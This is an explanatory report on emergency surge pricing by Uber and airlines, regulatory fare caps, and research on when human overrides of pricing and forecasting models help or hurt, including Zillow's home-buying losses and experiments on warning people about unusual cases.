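Surge pricing depends on drivers being willing to come. In a siege, some will stay away from the danger and others may be unable to get past the police. Uber did not say in its tweet or its apology how many extra drivers came. If the higher fare did draw drivers towards a gunman, it would be a mixed success at best, because it would have put them at risk.

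Higher fares also ration the cars already there, which is useful after a concert because people who aren't in a hurry can wait. In an emergency, higher fares direct cars to people with more money, who are not necessarily in more danger.

A company can keep the incentive for drivers without charging riders for it. Suppose the normal fare in the concert example is A$25, and Uber pays drivers double while riders pay the usual fare. About 141 cars come, and the company spends about A$3,500 extra. All 200 people still want a ride at that fare, so 59 have to wait. Whether that is better than pricing them out depends on how dangerous it is to wait. The company would also still need to decide whether drivers should go there at all.

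### New York's cap and manual suspension

Five months before the siege, Uber had agreed to limit its emergency prices in New York. *Emergency in New York?* (Snyder, 2014) reports that the agreement followed accusations of price gouging during Hurricane Sandy, and that Uber planned a similar policy for the whole United States. Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing* reports that the three-year agreement was based on a state law from the late 1970s, when heating oil prices were rising.

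An "abnormal disruption of the market" triggers the cap. City AM's *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general* lists extreme weather, power shortages, strikes, civil disorder, war and national or local emergencies. Uber must then stay within the range of prices it charged in the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest, each from a different day. If the multiplier's four highest daily peaks were 9, 6, 5 and 3.5, the cap would be 3.5.

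This limit is loose. For one snowstorm, Digital Trends reported caps of 3.5 times the normal fare for the cheaper UberX service and 2.8 times for Uber Black. A cap of 3.5 times would have lowered Sydney's A$100 minimum only to A$87.50. The cap makes more difference when prices are extreme. Mediaite's *NYC Brokers Deal with Uber to Cap Surge Pricing, Warns Other Companies* reports New York surges of up to nine times the normal fare on nights such as Halloween.

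The cap suits snowstorms because forecasters can predict them. In the storm that Digital Trends describes, the cap was due to start at 8 a.m. on a Saturday and last until the mayor declared the snow emergency over. Uber cannot schedule the cap for a bombing. It can work out the level in advance, but someone still has to decide that an emergency has begun.

Staff can suspend automatic pricing sooner if they are watching the news. When a bomb exploded in New York's Chelsea district in September 2016, Uber responded on Twitter very shortly after the first reports and well before customers complained, according to Fortune. Uber also appeared to be refunding surge fares, so some riders had probably paid them before the response took effect.

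A limit that applies all the time would avoid this delay. For example, the software could cap the multiplier at 2 until someone confirmed that the cause was a concert and not an attack. On an ordinary busy night, the company would lose some revenue for a few minutes and some riders would wait longer.

### IndiGo's cancellations and India's fare caps

In December 2025, the Indian airline IndiGo cancelled thousands of flights after failing to prepare for new rules on crew rest and night flying. From 3 to 5 December, it cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers (News On AIR, 2026). IndiGo carries close to two thirds of India's domestic passengers, so the other airlines could not carry all the stranded passengers.

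Fares on those airlines jumped from ₹5,000 (about $55) to between ₹30,000 and ₹35,000, the Delhi High Court later said (The Tribune, 2025). It isn't clear how much of this was automatic, but an ordinary revenue management system would also have raised fares. Suppose an IndiGo rival has 60 empty seats on a flight the day before departure and expects to sell 40 of them. The bid price is close to zero, so the cheap fares stay open. If IndiGo then cancels its flights on the route and 150 people want the 60 seats, the system closes the cheap fares. The demand is real, as it was in Sydney, and if 60 of those people would pay ₹30,000, the airline can fill the plane at that price.

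Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test* criticises rival airlines for raising fares instead of competing for stranded passengers. But a ministry statement reprinted in Aviation & Defence Universe's *Current Operational Status* (2025) describes those airlines as operating at full capacity. Lower fares on full planes would have changed who flew and what they paid, but not how many people flew.

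On Saturday 6 December, the government capped fares at between ₹7,500 for flights of up to 500 kilometres and ₹18,000 for the longest, according to The Hitavada's *Govt introduces airfare caps amid IndiGo flight disruptions* (2025). The caps excluded business class and flights under a government programme for regional routes. A government lawyer told the court that the caps had come within two days of the crisis. This is true if the crisis began on 4 December, when the Ministry of Civil Aviation published a release about the cancellations, but Kumar (2025), in *Centre slams brakes on soaring airfares amid chaos*, counts 6 December as the fifth day of disruption. IndiGo was already recovering by then, with 1,565 flights that day, up from 706 the day before.

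India's fare-monitoring unit wasn't designed for a sudden spike. In a parliamentary answer dated 4 December, *Hike in Air Fare During Festival Seasons*, the Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) explained that the unit checked 78 routes each month. It compared fares with the range the airline had declared, so a very high fare could pass the check. The ministry added that the government generally left fares to the market but had intervened in exceptional cases such as the pandemic.

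Air India said it had capped its fares from 4 December, two days before the order, according to Business Today (2025). Wolters Kluwer cites reports that the airline charged close to ₹60,000 between Delhi and Mumbai. Both accounts could be true if it sold those tickets earlier, in a higher class or for connecting flights.

| Safeguard | Trigger | How soon it acted |
|---|---|---|
| New York's cap on Uber | An abnormal market disruption, such as a storm | From a set hour, for a forecast snowstorm |
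| Manual suspension by Uber | A decision by staff | The same day in Sydney, very soon after the news in Chelsea |
| Air India's own cap | A decision by the airline | On 4 December, by the airline's account |
| India's fare caps | A ministry order | On 6 December, the fifth day of disruption |

The caps also took a long time to end. *India orders airlines to cap fares amid IndiGo traffic chaos* (Fatimah, 2025) reports that they were to remain until the situation had "fully" stabilised, and IndiGo expected to be back to normal by 10 to 15 December. The government lifted them only on 23 March 2026, when the war with Iran was raising airlines' costs. *India withdraws temporary domestic airfare caps from March 23* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes the decision as a way to ease that burden. An expiry date would have forced the ministry to review the caps sooner.

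### Instant repricing in the Middle East conflict

The war also changed demand in several ways at once. Many travellers cancelled hotel bookings in Dubai, airlines cut flights and fuel became more expensive. Fetcherr, an Israeli company whose pricing software nearly a dozen airlines use, says its system handled these changes immediately. In The Business Times' *Dynamic AI pricing could mean fewer cheap airline seats for travellers*, the company lists oil prices, flight cancellations, competitors leaving markets and changes in route demand among the factors the software used to reprice flights.

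This is a supplier's claim, and the article gives no measurements to support it. A test would compare the time of each event with the time of the first changed fare, and check whether the new fares were better than those an analyst would have set. Fetcherr also says its software raises revenue by filling more seats rather than raising ticket prices. That is an average, so it doesn't show what happened to fares on the routes where flights had disappeared.

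Even if the claim is true, faster software doesn't solve the problem Uber had in Sydney. When a competitor leaves a market, passengers have fewer alternatives, and software that maximises revenue will usually raise fares. Faster software would raise them sooner, unless the airline had also set an emergency limit on fares.

### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures at all US airports because of a communications failure. AVweb's *Nationwide Ground Stop Amid ATC Communications Problems* puts the start at about 3:54 p.m. Eastern Time. The FAA reopened the airspace at 8:15 p.m., according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*.

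The cancellation figures arrived much more slowly than the order. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that the tracking site FlightAware had counted 5,000 cancellations by 8 p.m. Early on Saturday, the count for Friday was 9,132. Later reports range from nearly 10,000, in Cyprus Mail's *Thousands of US flights canceled, delayed as air travel system recovers* (2026), to 12,462, in Case's *Travel technology creates a domino of fails*, which notes that some of those cancellations had other causes. Mathews's *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion* (2026) puts the total for Friday to Monday at about 20,000 cancellations and 35,000 delays.

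A hotel or car rental firm that waited for these counts would have seen only about half of Friday's cancellations by the time the airspace was about to reopen. The rental cars had gone long before that. WSB-TV's *With car rentals scarce, travelers affected by nationwide ground stop get creative* (2026) reported that none of the eight rental companies checked at Atlanta's airport had a car just before 6 p.m. The ground stop order would have been a far better trigger for an alert or a price limit, because it was public within minutes and didn't depend on bookings.

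The evidence on prices is mostly anecdotal. In Boston 25 News' *Flight canceled?*, one traveller said his hotel room had cost about double the usual price. He and his friends then paid about $2,000 for a rental car from Florida to Boston, which he said would normally cost less than $400. WSB-TV reported ride quotes in the thousands of dollars, but these were for travellers seeking rides to other states, so the surge multiplier can't be calculated from the quotes alone. It also can't be calculated from the $400 that a couple paid for a four-hour Uber ride from Detroit to Chicago, reported in Boston 25 News' *Outage math at the airport* (2026).

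High airfares that month are not evidence of emergency pricing either. The travel site Kayak found that domestic fares for Thanksgiving averaged about $469, up 57% on the year before, but it measured them two weeks before the holiday, at about the time of the ground stop. Cyprus Mail's *FAA outage and high fares reshape Thanksgiving travel plans* (2026) cites the booking app Hopper, which attributes the increase partly to months of high fuel prices caused by the conflict in Iran.

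The argument that high prices attract supply is weaker for rental cars than for Uber. Off-duty drivers can start work within minutes, but a rental company can't quickly bring in cars from another city. Marketplace's *Travelers flooded car rental agencies after planes were grounded* (2026) adds that flight disruptions lead to more one-way rentals, which leave cars in the wrong places and cost money to correct. That may justify part of the higher price. A high price can also help a fixed number of cars serve more people by encouraging them to share, as the friends driving to Boston did. But people shared for other reasons too. One traveller in Atlanta offered a stranger a seat after hearing that they were both going to Indiana.

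The disruption also moved demand between businesses. Hotels at the destinations lost guests, while hotels near the airports had people looking for a room that night. Case suggests feeding airport departure data to hotels so they can prepare before stranded passengers start searching. The data would help hotels find staff and keep rooms free, but it would also let pricing software raise rates earlier.

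Sales records from that evening are a poor guide to demand. Passengers had trouble booking with the railway Amtrak for four hours, although its trains were running normally. Amtrak attributed the problem to a system update, and Case writes that extra demand may have made it worse. Amtrak's records would therefore show too few bookings for a night when unusually many people wanted a train. A hotel near an airport would have the opposite problem, with every room sold at double the usual rate. It would need to mark the night as abnormal, as some companies did with the lockdown months.

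## When people override forecasts and prices: retail, hotels and Zillow

Many responses to a shock depend on a person overriding a model, which means changing or ignoring its forecast or price. Airline analysts did this in 2020 when they corrected forecasts by hand, and so did Uber's staff when they suspended surge pricing. Companies also allow overrides in ordinary weeks, so researchers have been able to measure whether overrides improve accuracy or profit.

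In theory, an override improves a forecast when the person knows something the model lacks, and worsens it when the person reacts to noise. Suppose the model misses an effect of size *s*, and a person who knows about it corrects the forecast with an error of *n*. If *s*, *n* and ordinary random variation are unrelated, the correction lowers the average squared error by *s*² − *n*². A hotel manager who hears of a border closure that will keep 96 guests away can misjudge its effect by 40 and still cut the typical error from about 96 guests to about 40. On an ordinary night, *s* is zero. If the manager then changes the forecast by five guests because last week was quiet, the typical error rises from about 6.2 guests, which is the random variation alone, to about 8.

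### Optimistic corrections to sales forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual demand at four companies. When people adjusted the forecasts, larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

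*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, describes how the four companies made their forecasts. Three of them made drugs, food and household products, and the fourth was a retailer. Software used past sales to forecast each product's sales for the next month or week. Staff from sales, marketing and production then met and changed some of the forecasts, using promotion plans, weather forecasts and news from customers. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer changed about 10%.

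The table shows the median error before and after these corrections, and how often they were in the right direction. A correction counts as small if it was below the company's median for corrections in the same direction, and large if it was above.

| Corrections | Error before | Error after | Right direction, small | Right direction, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
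| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

The retailer's upward corrections doubled the median error. About half were in the wrong direction, and the software had not been underestimating demand for those products. At the manufacturers, upward corrections lowered the median error slightly but raised the average error from 29% to 40%, because some were very bad.

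A correction in the right direction can also be too large. It improves the forecast only if it is less than twice the size needed. If the software forecasts 200 sales and the true figure will be 100, a cut to 150 halves the error, a cut to 20 reduces it from 100 to 80, and a cut to zero leaves it at 100. About a third of upward corrections were in the right direction but too large. Downward corrections were more often too small, which still reduces the error.

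Percentage errors make upward corrections look somewhat worse than they are. A forecast of 100 for actual sales of 50 has an error of 100%, while a forecast of 50 for actual sales of 100 has an error of 50%. But this can't explain why upward corrections were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues blame optimism. They also considered whether the forecasters had expected an event one period too early. If so, few of the manufacturers' next corrections should have been in the wrong direction again, but 33% were, which is about the usual rate.

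These results fit the theory, but they are indirect evidence for it. Nobody recorded what the forecasters knew, so Fildes and colleagues use the size of a correction as a sign of how reliable the forecasters thought their information was. Some corrections may instead have been a response to poor software. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate than either the software or the staff. The staff also missed information in their own records. After upward corrections, about 57% of one week's error tended to return the next week, other things being equal, although the latest sales figures were still provisional when the staff made the forecast.

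### Car parts and fashion discounts

More accurate forecasts don't necessarily bring more profit, so some companies have tested how overrides affect profit. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, report on a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could overrule a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining products.

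The results for growing products fit the theory well. A new part has a short sales history, and a merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age at which the part fails. For a mature part, the tool has years of data and the merchant has less to add. The results for declining products fit less well, because demand for them is changing too and one might expect a person to notice before the tool does. Merchants may have been slow to give up on products they had once sold well, but the overall results can't confirm this. The results do suggest that a company should decide product by product who may override the tool.

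Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, tested price overrides in two randomised experiments, described in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024). Its software forecasts each product's weekly demand at 15 discount levels and chooses a discount for each country. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, can then set a deeper discount, but it has to be the same in every country. These overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. Three of the paper's four authors work at Zalando.

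In both experiments, Zalando secretly blocked managers' overrides for a random group of products, so those products kept the software's price. The first lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk, Zalando included only the half of overrides it expected to do worst, based on the predicted difference in profit margin between the software's price and the manager's. The second lasted 13 days, covered 650,000 products in eight countries, and included overrides regardless of their predicted quality. The table shows the effect of blocking on products for which managers had proposed a discount.

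| Outcome | First experiment (worst half) | Second experiment (all overrides) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No clear change |

The gain of 237% was probably small in euros, because half of these products would have made a profit with the managers' discounts and the other half a loss, leaving a small total. If that total was €1, for example, blocking the discounts raised it to €3.37.

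The second experiment gives a fairer picture of the managers' work. Blocking all their overrides reduced revenue without clearly raising profit. When the researchers split the overrides by predicted quality, blocking the better half reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, though that increase could have been due to chance. Both experiments were also short. Managers often discount overstocked products, and two weeks of sales can't show what the company later lost on items it failed to clear.

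Zalando's results complicate the theory because some of the harm probably came from applying a uniform discount across countries, rather than from managers reacting to noise. A manager could be right that a jacket had gone out of fashion in Germany and still lose money by discounting it in Italy, where it was selling well.

The good overrides are harder to explain. The software's own forecast could identify the better half of the overrides, which would be surprising if their value came from information that only managers had. Huelden and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Zalando, to prevent accidents, limits how far the software can change a price in a week. Managers can go further, so some overrides may have helped by making a change that the software also predicted would be profitable but wasn't allowed to make.

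The researchers also cite an experiment by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, who built a model that imitated salespeople's past pricing in business-to-business sales. Its recommendations increased profit, even though such a model has no private information about today's customer. It may have helped because it applied the salespeople's usual judgement more consistently than they did, which would support the idea that people react to noise.

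### When nobody changes the price

Retail studies mostly measure the changes people make, but failing to make changes may be the larger problem at hotels. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels that received price recommendations from an outside company. Eight were in resorts and one was in a city, each with about 50 rooms. The data cover about 14 months and contain almost six million daily records of recommended and actual prices, along with about 60,000 bookings.

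The recommendation for a given room and arrival date changed about once a week, but managers changed the price only about once every 35 days. The hotels were family-run, and pricing was a small part of a manager's week. The probability that a manager would change the price on a given day was below 1% if the recommendation hadn't moved since the last change, and still only about 11% if it had moved by more than 10%.

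Where the hotel's price had previously matched the recommendation, managers who did act copied the recommendation exactly in about 84% of cases, and in 95% when it had moved by more than 10%. Across all the data, managers copied it about two thirds of the time. The software makes copying easy because managers can accept a set of recommendations with one click but have to open another screen to enter a different price.

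Managers who entered their own price made only about 72% of the recommended change on average, so a suggested 10% increase became about 7%. Garcia and colleagues conclude that the recommendations are exaggerated and that managers know it. The pricing company wants hotels to react faster, and a busy manager is more likely to notice a bigger gap between the current and recommended price. The researchers estimate that the software recommends a change of about 12% when 10% is needed. They had no access to the pricing algorithm, though, and inferred the exaggeration from managers' behaviour. Managers who were merely cautious might behave in much the same way.

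The study is one of the few that try to measure private information. In its estimates for all nine hotels together, information available only to the software would typically change the best price by 3.8%. The manager's private information has two parts, worth 5.3% and 1.9%. Squaring these figures and adding the manager's two parts together gives 14.4 for the software and 31.7 for the manager, so the manager has about 2.2 times as much private information by this measure. The paper puts the ratio at "at least five times", which doesn't match its estimates.

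Managers don't use most of this knowledge when they set prices, because doing so takes time. According to the researchers' model, the managers' decisions prevented only 1% to 3% of the profit loss a hotel would have if it never changed its prices. Letting the software set every price would prevent 4% to 36% of it, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the improvement would come from changing prices more often. No hotel in the study let the software set every price, and the researchers had to infer the best price because they couldn't observe it.

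Workload also matters in shops. According to Garcia and colleagues, *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) found that the number of prices managers had to set at a large fashion retailer was a key influence on how closely they followed recommendations. When people are busy, whether they accept or reject a price is therefore weak evidence of whether they think it is right.

Airline analysts have more time for pricing because it is their job. *The value of analyst interaction with revenue management systems* (Zeni, 2003) describes an experiment at US Airways that separated the analysts' effect from the system's and found that analysts added up to 3% in revenue. Rennie and colleagues draw on the same study but give the figure as about 3% of the additional revenue, which would be far less. If an airline earned $1 billion, including $50 million of additional revenue, 3% of the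 total would be $30 million, while 3% of the additional revenue would be only $1.5 million. Zeni's own summary supports the larger figure, but as an upper limit.

Rennie and colleagues also cite Mukhopadhyay and others, who found that analysts can raise revenue significantly if they reliably improve the forecasts for critical flights. This is hard to do, because an analyst has to choose both the right flights and the right corrections.

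### What ordinary weeks can tell us about a shock

None of these studies isolates the effect of overrides during a sudden shock, and there don't seem to be any field experiments from 2025 or 2026 that do, although the hotel study by Garcia and colleagues appeared in final form in *Management Science* in January 2026. Airlines overrode their forecasts on a huge scale in 2020 but had no comparison group of flights whose forecasts analysts left alone.

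The supply-chain results are moderately encouraging. Large downward corrections, the kind needed after a wave of cancellations, were in the right direction about 80% of the time. But the forecasters were mostly dealing with familiar events such as promotions, and were forecasting only one week or month ahead. Nearly half of their downward corrections were too small. Those corrections still improved the forecasts, but a hotel that lowers its forecast from 200 guests to 150 will be badly prepared if 80 come.

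The hotel estimates suggest how much more valuable a manager's knowledge would become in a shock. On the pooled figures, the software has about 31% of the information that determines the best price, so leaving every decision to it would avoid about 31% of the loss from never changing prices. If the manager also had news that the software lacked, and that news would typically move the best price by 20%, the software's share would fall to about 3%. Delegating prices to the software could therefore be right in most weeks but badly wrong in the week of a border closure, when the manager would also have a much stronger reason to log in.

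Zalando's method of filtering overrides could fail at the same moment, because it uses the software's own forecast to predict which overrides will lose money. If a hotel manager cut the overbooking limit after hearing about a closure, a filter still using a forecast of ordinary demand would predict empty rooms and lost revenue, and would block the change. A company that uses such a filter needs a way to bypass it for events that the forecast doesn't include.

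People can correct some failures without private information. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that automatic pricing raised to $23 million and thousands of products that it cut to £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who saw those prices could have stopped them, but nobody was checking.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 through its Zillow Offers business. It made owners cash offers, lightly renovated the homes it bought and tried to resell them within a few months. To make an offer, Zillow had to estimate the home's current value, forecast the resale price, and subtract its own costs and fee. If it expected to sell a home for $420,000 and needed $40,000 for repairs, holding costs and its fee, it could offer $380,000. From February 2021, Zillow used its automatic valuation, the Zestimate,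 as the initial offer for some homes.

Zillow greatly increased its home purchases in 2021. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to its letter to shareholders of 2 November 2021. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each of the 9,790 it held at the end of the quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter and announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its annual report shows a loss of $881 million for the home-buying segment in 2021.

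The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Zillow had limited its pricing experts' ability to question the software's valuations as the company tried to buy homes faster. Shareholders who sued Zillow made similar allegations, and also claimed that managers had added money to the software's prices to win more homes. If so, managers were overriding the software while the pricing experts had less freedom to do so. The managers' overrides would have been upward changes in pursuit of growth, much like the optimistic corrections in the supply-chain study.

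Zillow blamed the unpredictability of home prices, which it said "far exceeds what we anticipated". This is plausible, because the company had to forecast prices months ahead and the rapid rise in American house prices was slowing. But its larger rival Opendoor bought about 15,000 homes in the same quarter and reported a gross profit of about $200 million. Both companies faced a market that was hard to predict, so unpredictability alone can't explain why Zillow did so much worse.

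Adverse selection can cause losses even if the valuations are right on average. Suppose the software values 100 similar homes at $400,000 each. Half are worth $420,000, and the other half are worth $380,000 because of damp or a noisy neighbour. If Zillow offers $400,000 for each, the owners of the better homes refuse and the owners of the worse ones accept, so Zillow overpays by $20,000 for every home it buys. A local expert who visits the home can reduce this loss by finding out what the seller already knows, which is the kind of private information that makes an override worthwhile.

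Growth targets make the problem worse. If Zillow added $10,000 to every offer in the example, it would overpay by $30,000 for the worse homes and still not win the better ones. A company under pressure to buy might see a rise in accepted offers as a success, when it could mean the company is offering too much.

Renovation capacity also constrained Zillow. On 18 October 2021, two weeks before it announced the closure, Zillow stopped signing new home-purchase contracts for the rest of the year, citing a renovation backlog and shortages of workers and supplies. If a home costs $2,500 a month to hold, a three-month wait for a builder adds $7,500. The wait also makes the resale price harder to predict. If monthly surprises in house prices are independent, the uncertainty is about 41% greater over six months than over three.

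Zillow's published totals can't separate these causes. If adverse selection was the main cause, the software should have overvalued the homes Zillow bought more than the homes whose owners refused its offers. If it was growth targets, the losses should be concentrated in homes for which managers had raised the offer. If it was the backlog, the homes that waited longest for renovation should have lost the most. We also can't say how much money overrides by Zillow's experts would have saved, because we don't know what prices they would have chosen. They might have spotted the damp house, but they had no obvious advantage over the software in predicting when national price growth would slow.

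## Warning people that a case is unusual: experiments

The field studies found that people change many forecasts that were fine, so a warning that a case is unusual might help them better choose which forecasts to change. In most experiments on such warnings, people recruited online did small prediction tasks, and they may react differently from hotel managers. But the researchers could choose cases where they knew the model was badly wrong, which is rarely possible in the field.

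### One bedroom and three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. The simpler version of the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. It works well for ordinary apartments but ignores the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it predicts a price of about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than if the apartment had one bathroom.

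The first experiment had five groups of about 250 people. One group had no model. The other four saw predictions from a model with two or eight inputs, either alone or with the amount each input added to the price. After ten practice apartments, participants assessed twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. The two unusual apartments came last, because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

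| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Effect of showing the model's workings on the three-bathroom apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | People stayed closer to the excessive price |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole United States | People stayed closer to the excessive price |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | No detectable difference |
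| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning | Closer to the excessive price without the warning, no detectable difference with it |

People who saw the workings of the two-input model were better at guessing its predictions, but in the first two experiments, seeing the workings made them worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment. On ordinary apartments, any version of the model made people more accurate, although they would have done better by copying its predictions. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the people without a model were the most accurate. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary by researchers on their own studies, similarly claims that experts tend to perform worse when an AI gives them bad predictions.

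Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd mix of rooms. The third experiment fits this explanation, since people who first price an apartment themselves have to look at its rooms. But it also dropped the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction. Someone who correctly guesses that the model will predict $1.5 million may then keep their own estimate close to that figure, so the third experiment alone can't separate the two explanations.

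### Pointing out the odd feature

The fourth experiment left out the guessing step for everyone. Half the participants saw a red message above the unusual apartments that said "This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms" and asked them to take this into account. One of the apartments had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, and the model priced it at about $1.1 million.

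The message moved people's estimates further below the model's price for both apartments. Without the message, people who saw the model's workings again did worse than people who saw only the prediction, so staying close to their own guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the two groups didn't differ significantly. This makes distraction a plausible cause, although the researchers didn't measure what participants looked at.

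It would be harder for a hotel's software to give such a specific warning. The researchers built the two apartments around a weakness they had found in the model, so their message named exactly the feature that caused the error. Both apartments were also invented and had no true price, so the experiment shows that people moved away from a clearly excessive prediction, but not how close they came to the right one.

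*Warnings and Endorsements* measures how far people's predictions are from the best possible one. Its premise is that people adjust a model's predictions by too similar an amount in ordinary and unusual cases. Suppose a hotel forecast is typically 4 guests too high on ordinary nights and 60 too high during a disruption. A manager who always subtracts 30 will be 26 guests too low on ordinary nights and 30 too high during the disruption. In the experiment, participants who faced a mixture of cases strayed 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than participants who faced only one kind.

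In a second experiment, a warning on unusual cases reduced this distance by 35% on average. An endorsement, which told people that a case was like the training data, reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. The messages also helped with cases just outside the range of the training data.

### Unfamiliar cases without a warning

People may notice unfamiliar cases by themselves. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested this with three models, each of which was also given cases unlike those it was trained on. Two models learned from older defendants and also made predictions about defendants under 25 or 26. The third learned to recognise professions from longer biographies and also classified biographies of fewer than 281 characters. In each task, 1,296 participants each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar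 cases. The table shows the accuracy of the models and of people working without them.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant break the terms of release before trial? | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Will a defendant reoffend within two years? | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| What is this person's profession? | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

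On familiar cases, people with the model's help were less accurate than the model alone. On unfamiliar ones the gap was smaller, but they still didn't reliably beat the model. In the court tasks, the gap narrowed mainly because the models' accuracy had fallen to little better than chance. Unaided people also did worse on the younger defendants.

People sometimes seemed to notice the models' mistakes. In the court tasks, they agreed with wrong predictions less often when the defendants were young. With the biographies, however, people agreed with the model more on the unfamiliar cases than on the familiar ones. A hotel therefore can't count on its manager to notice when a case is too unusual for the model.

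Liu and colleagues also let some participants experiment with the model, for example by changing a defendant's age to see how the prediction changed. In the court tasks, these participants found the model's help more useful, but they were no more accurate. They also paid more attention to age and race, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. Similarly, managers may like an alert screen but make no better decisions with it.

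*To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes the problem as common in practice. It cites this study and *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), in which Chiang and Yin examined how people rely on models under covariate shift.

### Unsure, unfamiliar or recently wrong

A warning about a forecast can mean several things, and each kind fails in different conditions.

| Message | What the software checks | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
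| "The model is unsure" | The model's own probabilities or intervals | The model is confident about something it has never seen |
| "This input is unlike the training data" | How far the new booking is from past ones | The booking looks ordinary but guests now behave differently |
| "Recent forecasts have been wrong" | Forecasts against outcomes | The outcomes come too late |

A model can give an extreme probability for unfamiliar input because it extends a pattern learned from familiar data. Suppose a cancellation model feeds −2 + 0.02 × lead time in days into the logistic function. It gives a booking made 30 days ahead a 20% probability of cancellation, and one made 100 days ahead 50%. It gives a booking made 500 days ahead 99.97%, even if no booking in the training data was made more than a year ahead. A manager would read that result as near certainty, although the model has only extended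 its curve.

XGBoost and other methods built on decision trees group the 500-day booking with the longest lead times in their training data instead of extending a curve. They give it a similar probability, without any sign that the data contained no lead time this long. Both kinds of model also have only two possible outcomes, the guest cancels or stays, and the two probabilities always add up to 100%, so the message "the model is unsure" would not appear for this booking.

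An input check would catch the 500-day booking, but not the ordinary-looking bookings that guests cancel after a border closure. A system that also sends endorsements might reassure the manager that these bookings are familiar. An endorsement should therefore list what the software has checked, such as lead times and room types, rather than call the forecast safe.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal such a change, but only after some outcomes are known, and even then people may not use the comparison well. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju) cites earlier work in which people struggled to evaluate AI systems that made forecasting errors. However, Liu and colleagues cite the experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) as evidence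 that people's trust in a model is affected by both the accuracy they are told about and the accuracy they observe.

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin found in randomised experiments that people who get little feedback on a model's performance judge it partly by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. A hotel manager who waits weeks for outcomes might trust a model because it correctly predicts a full house at New Year, even though that is no evidence that it can forecast demand after a border closure.

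Software can also combine two of the messages in a single score. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes an online study that showed users a measure of how familiar the data were, presented as a confidence score. People trusted predictions with low scores less and were less willing to act on them. A single score is easy to read, but it doesn't show the reason for the doubt. If guests are simply hard to predict, the hotel needs a wider safety margin, but if the bookings are unfamiliar, the manager should find out what has changed.

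### Where recent experiments disagree

General cautions often make people rely less on an AI without helping them choose when to rely on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, and others saw the uncertain parts of the AI's answer highlighted. Both methods reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but generally didn't help people distinguish good advice from bad. In some groups, people became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or after rejecting it when it was right.

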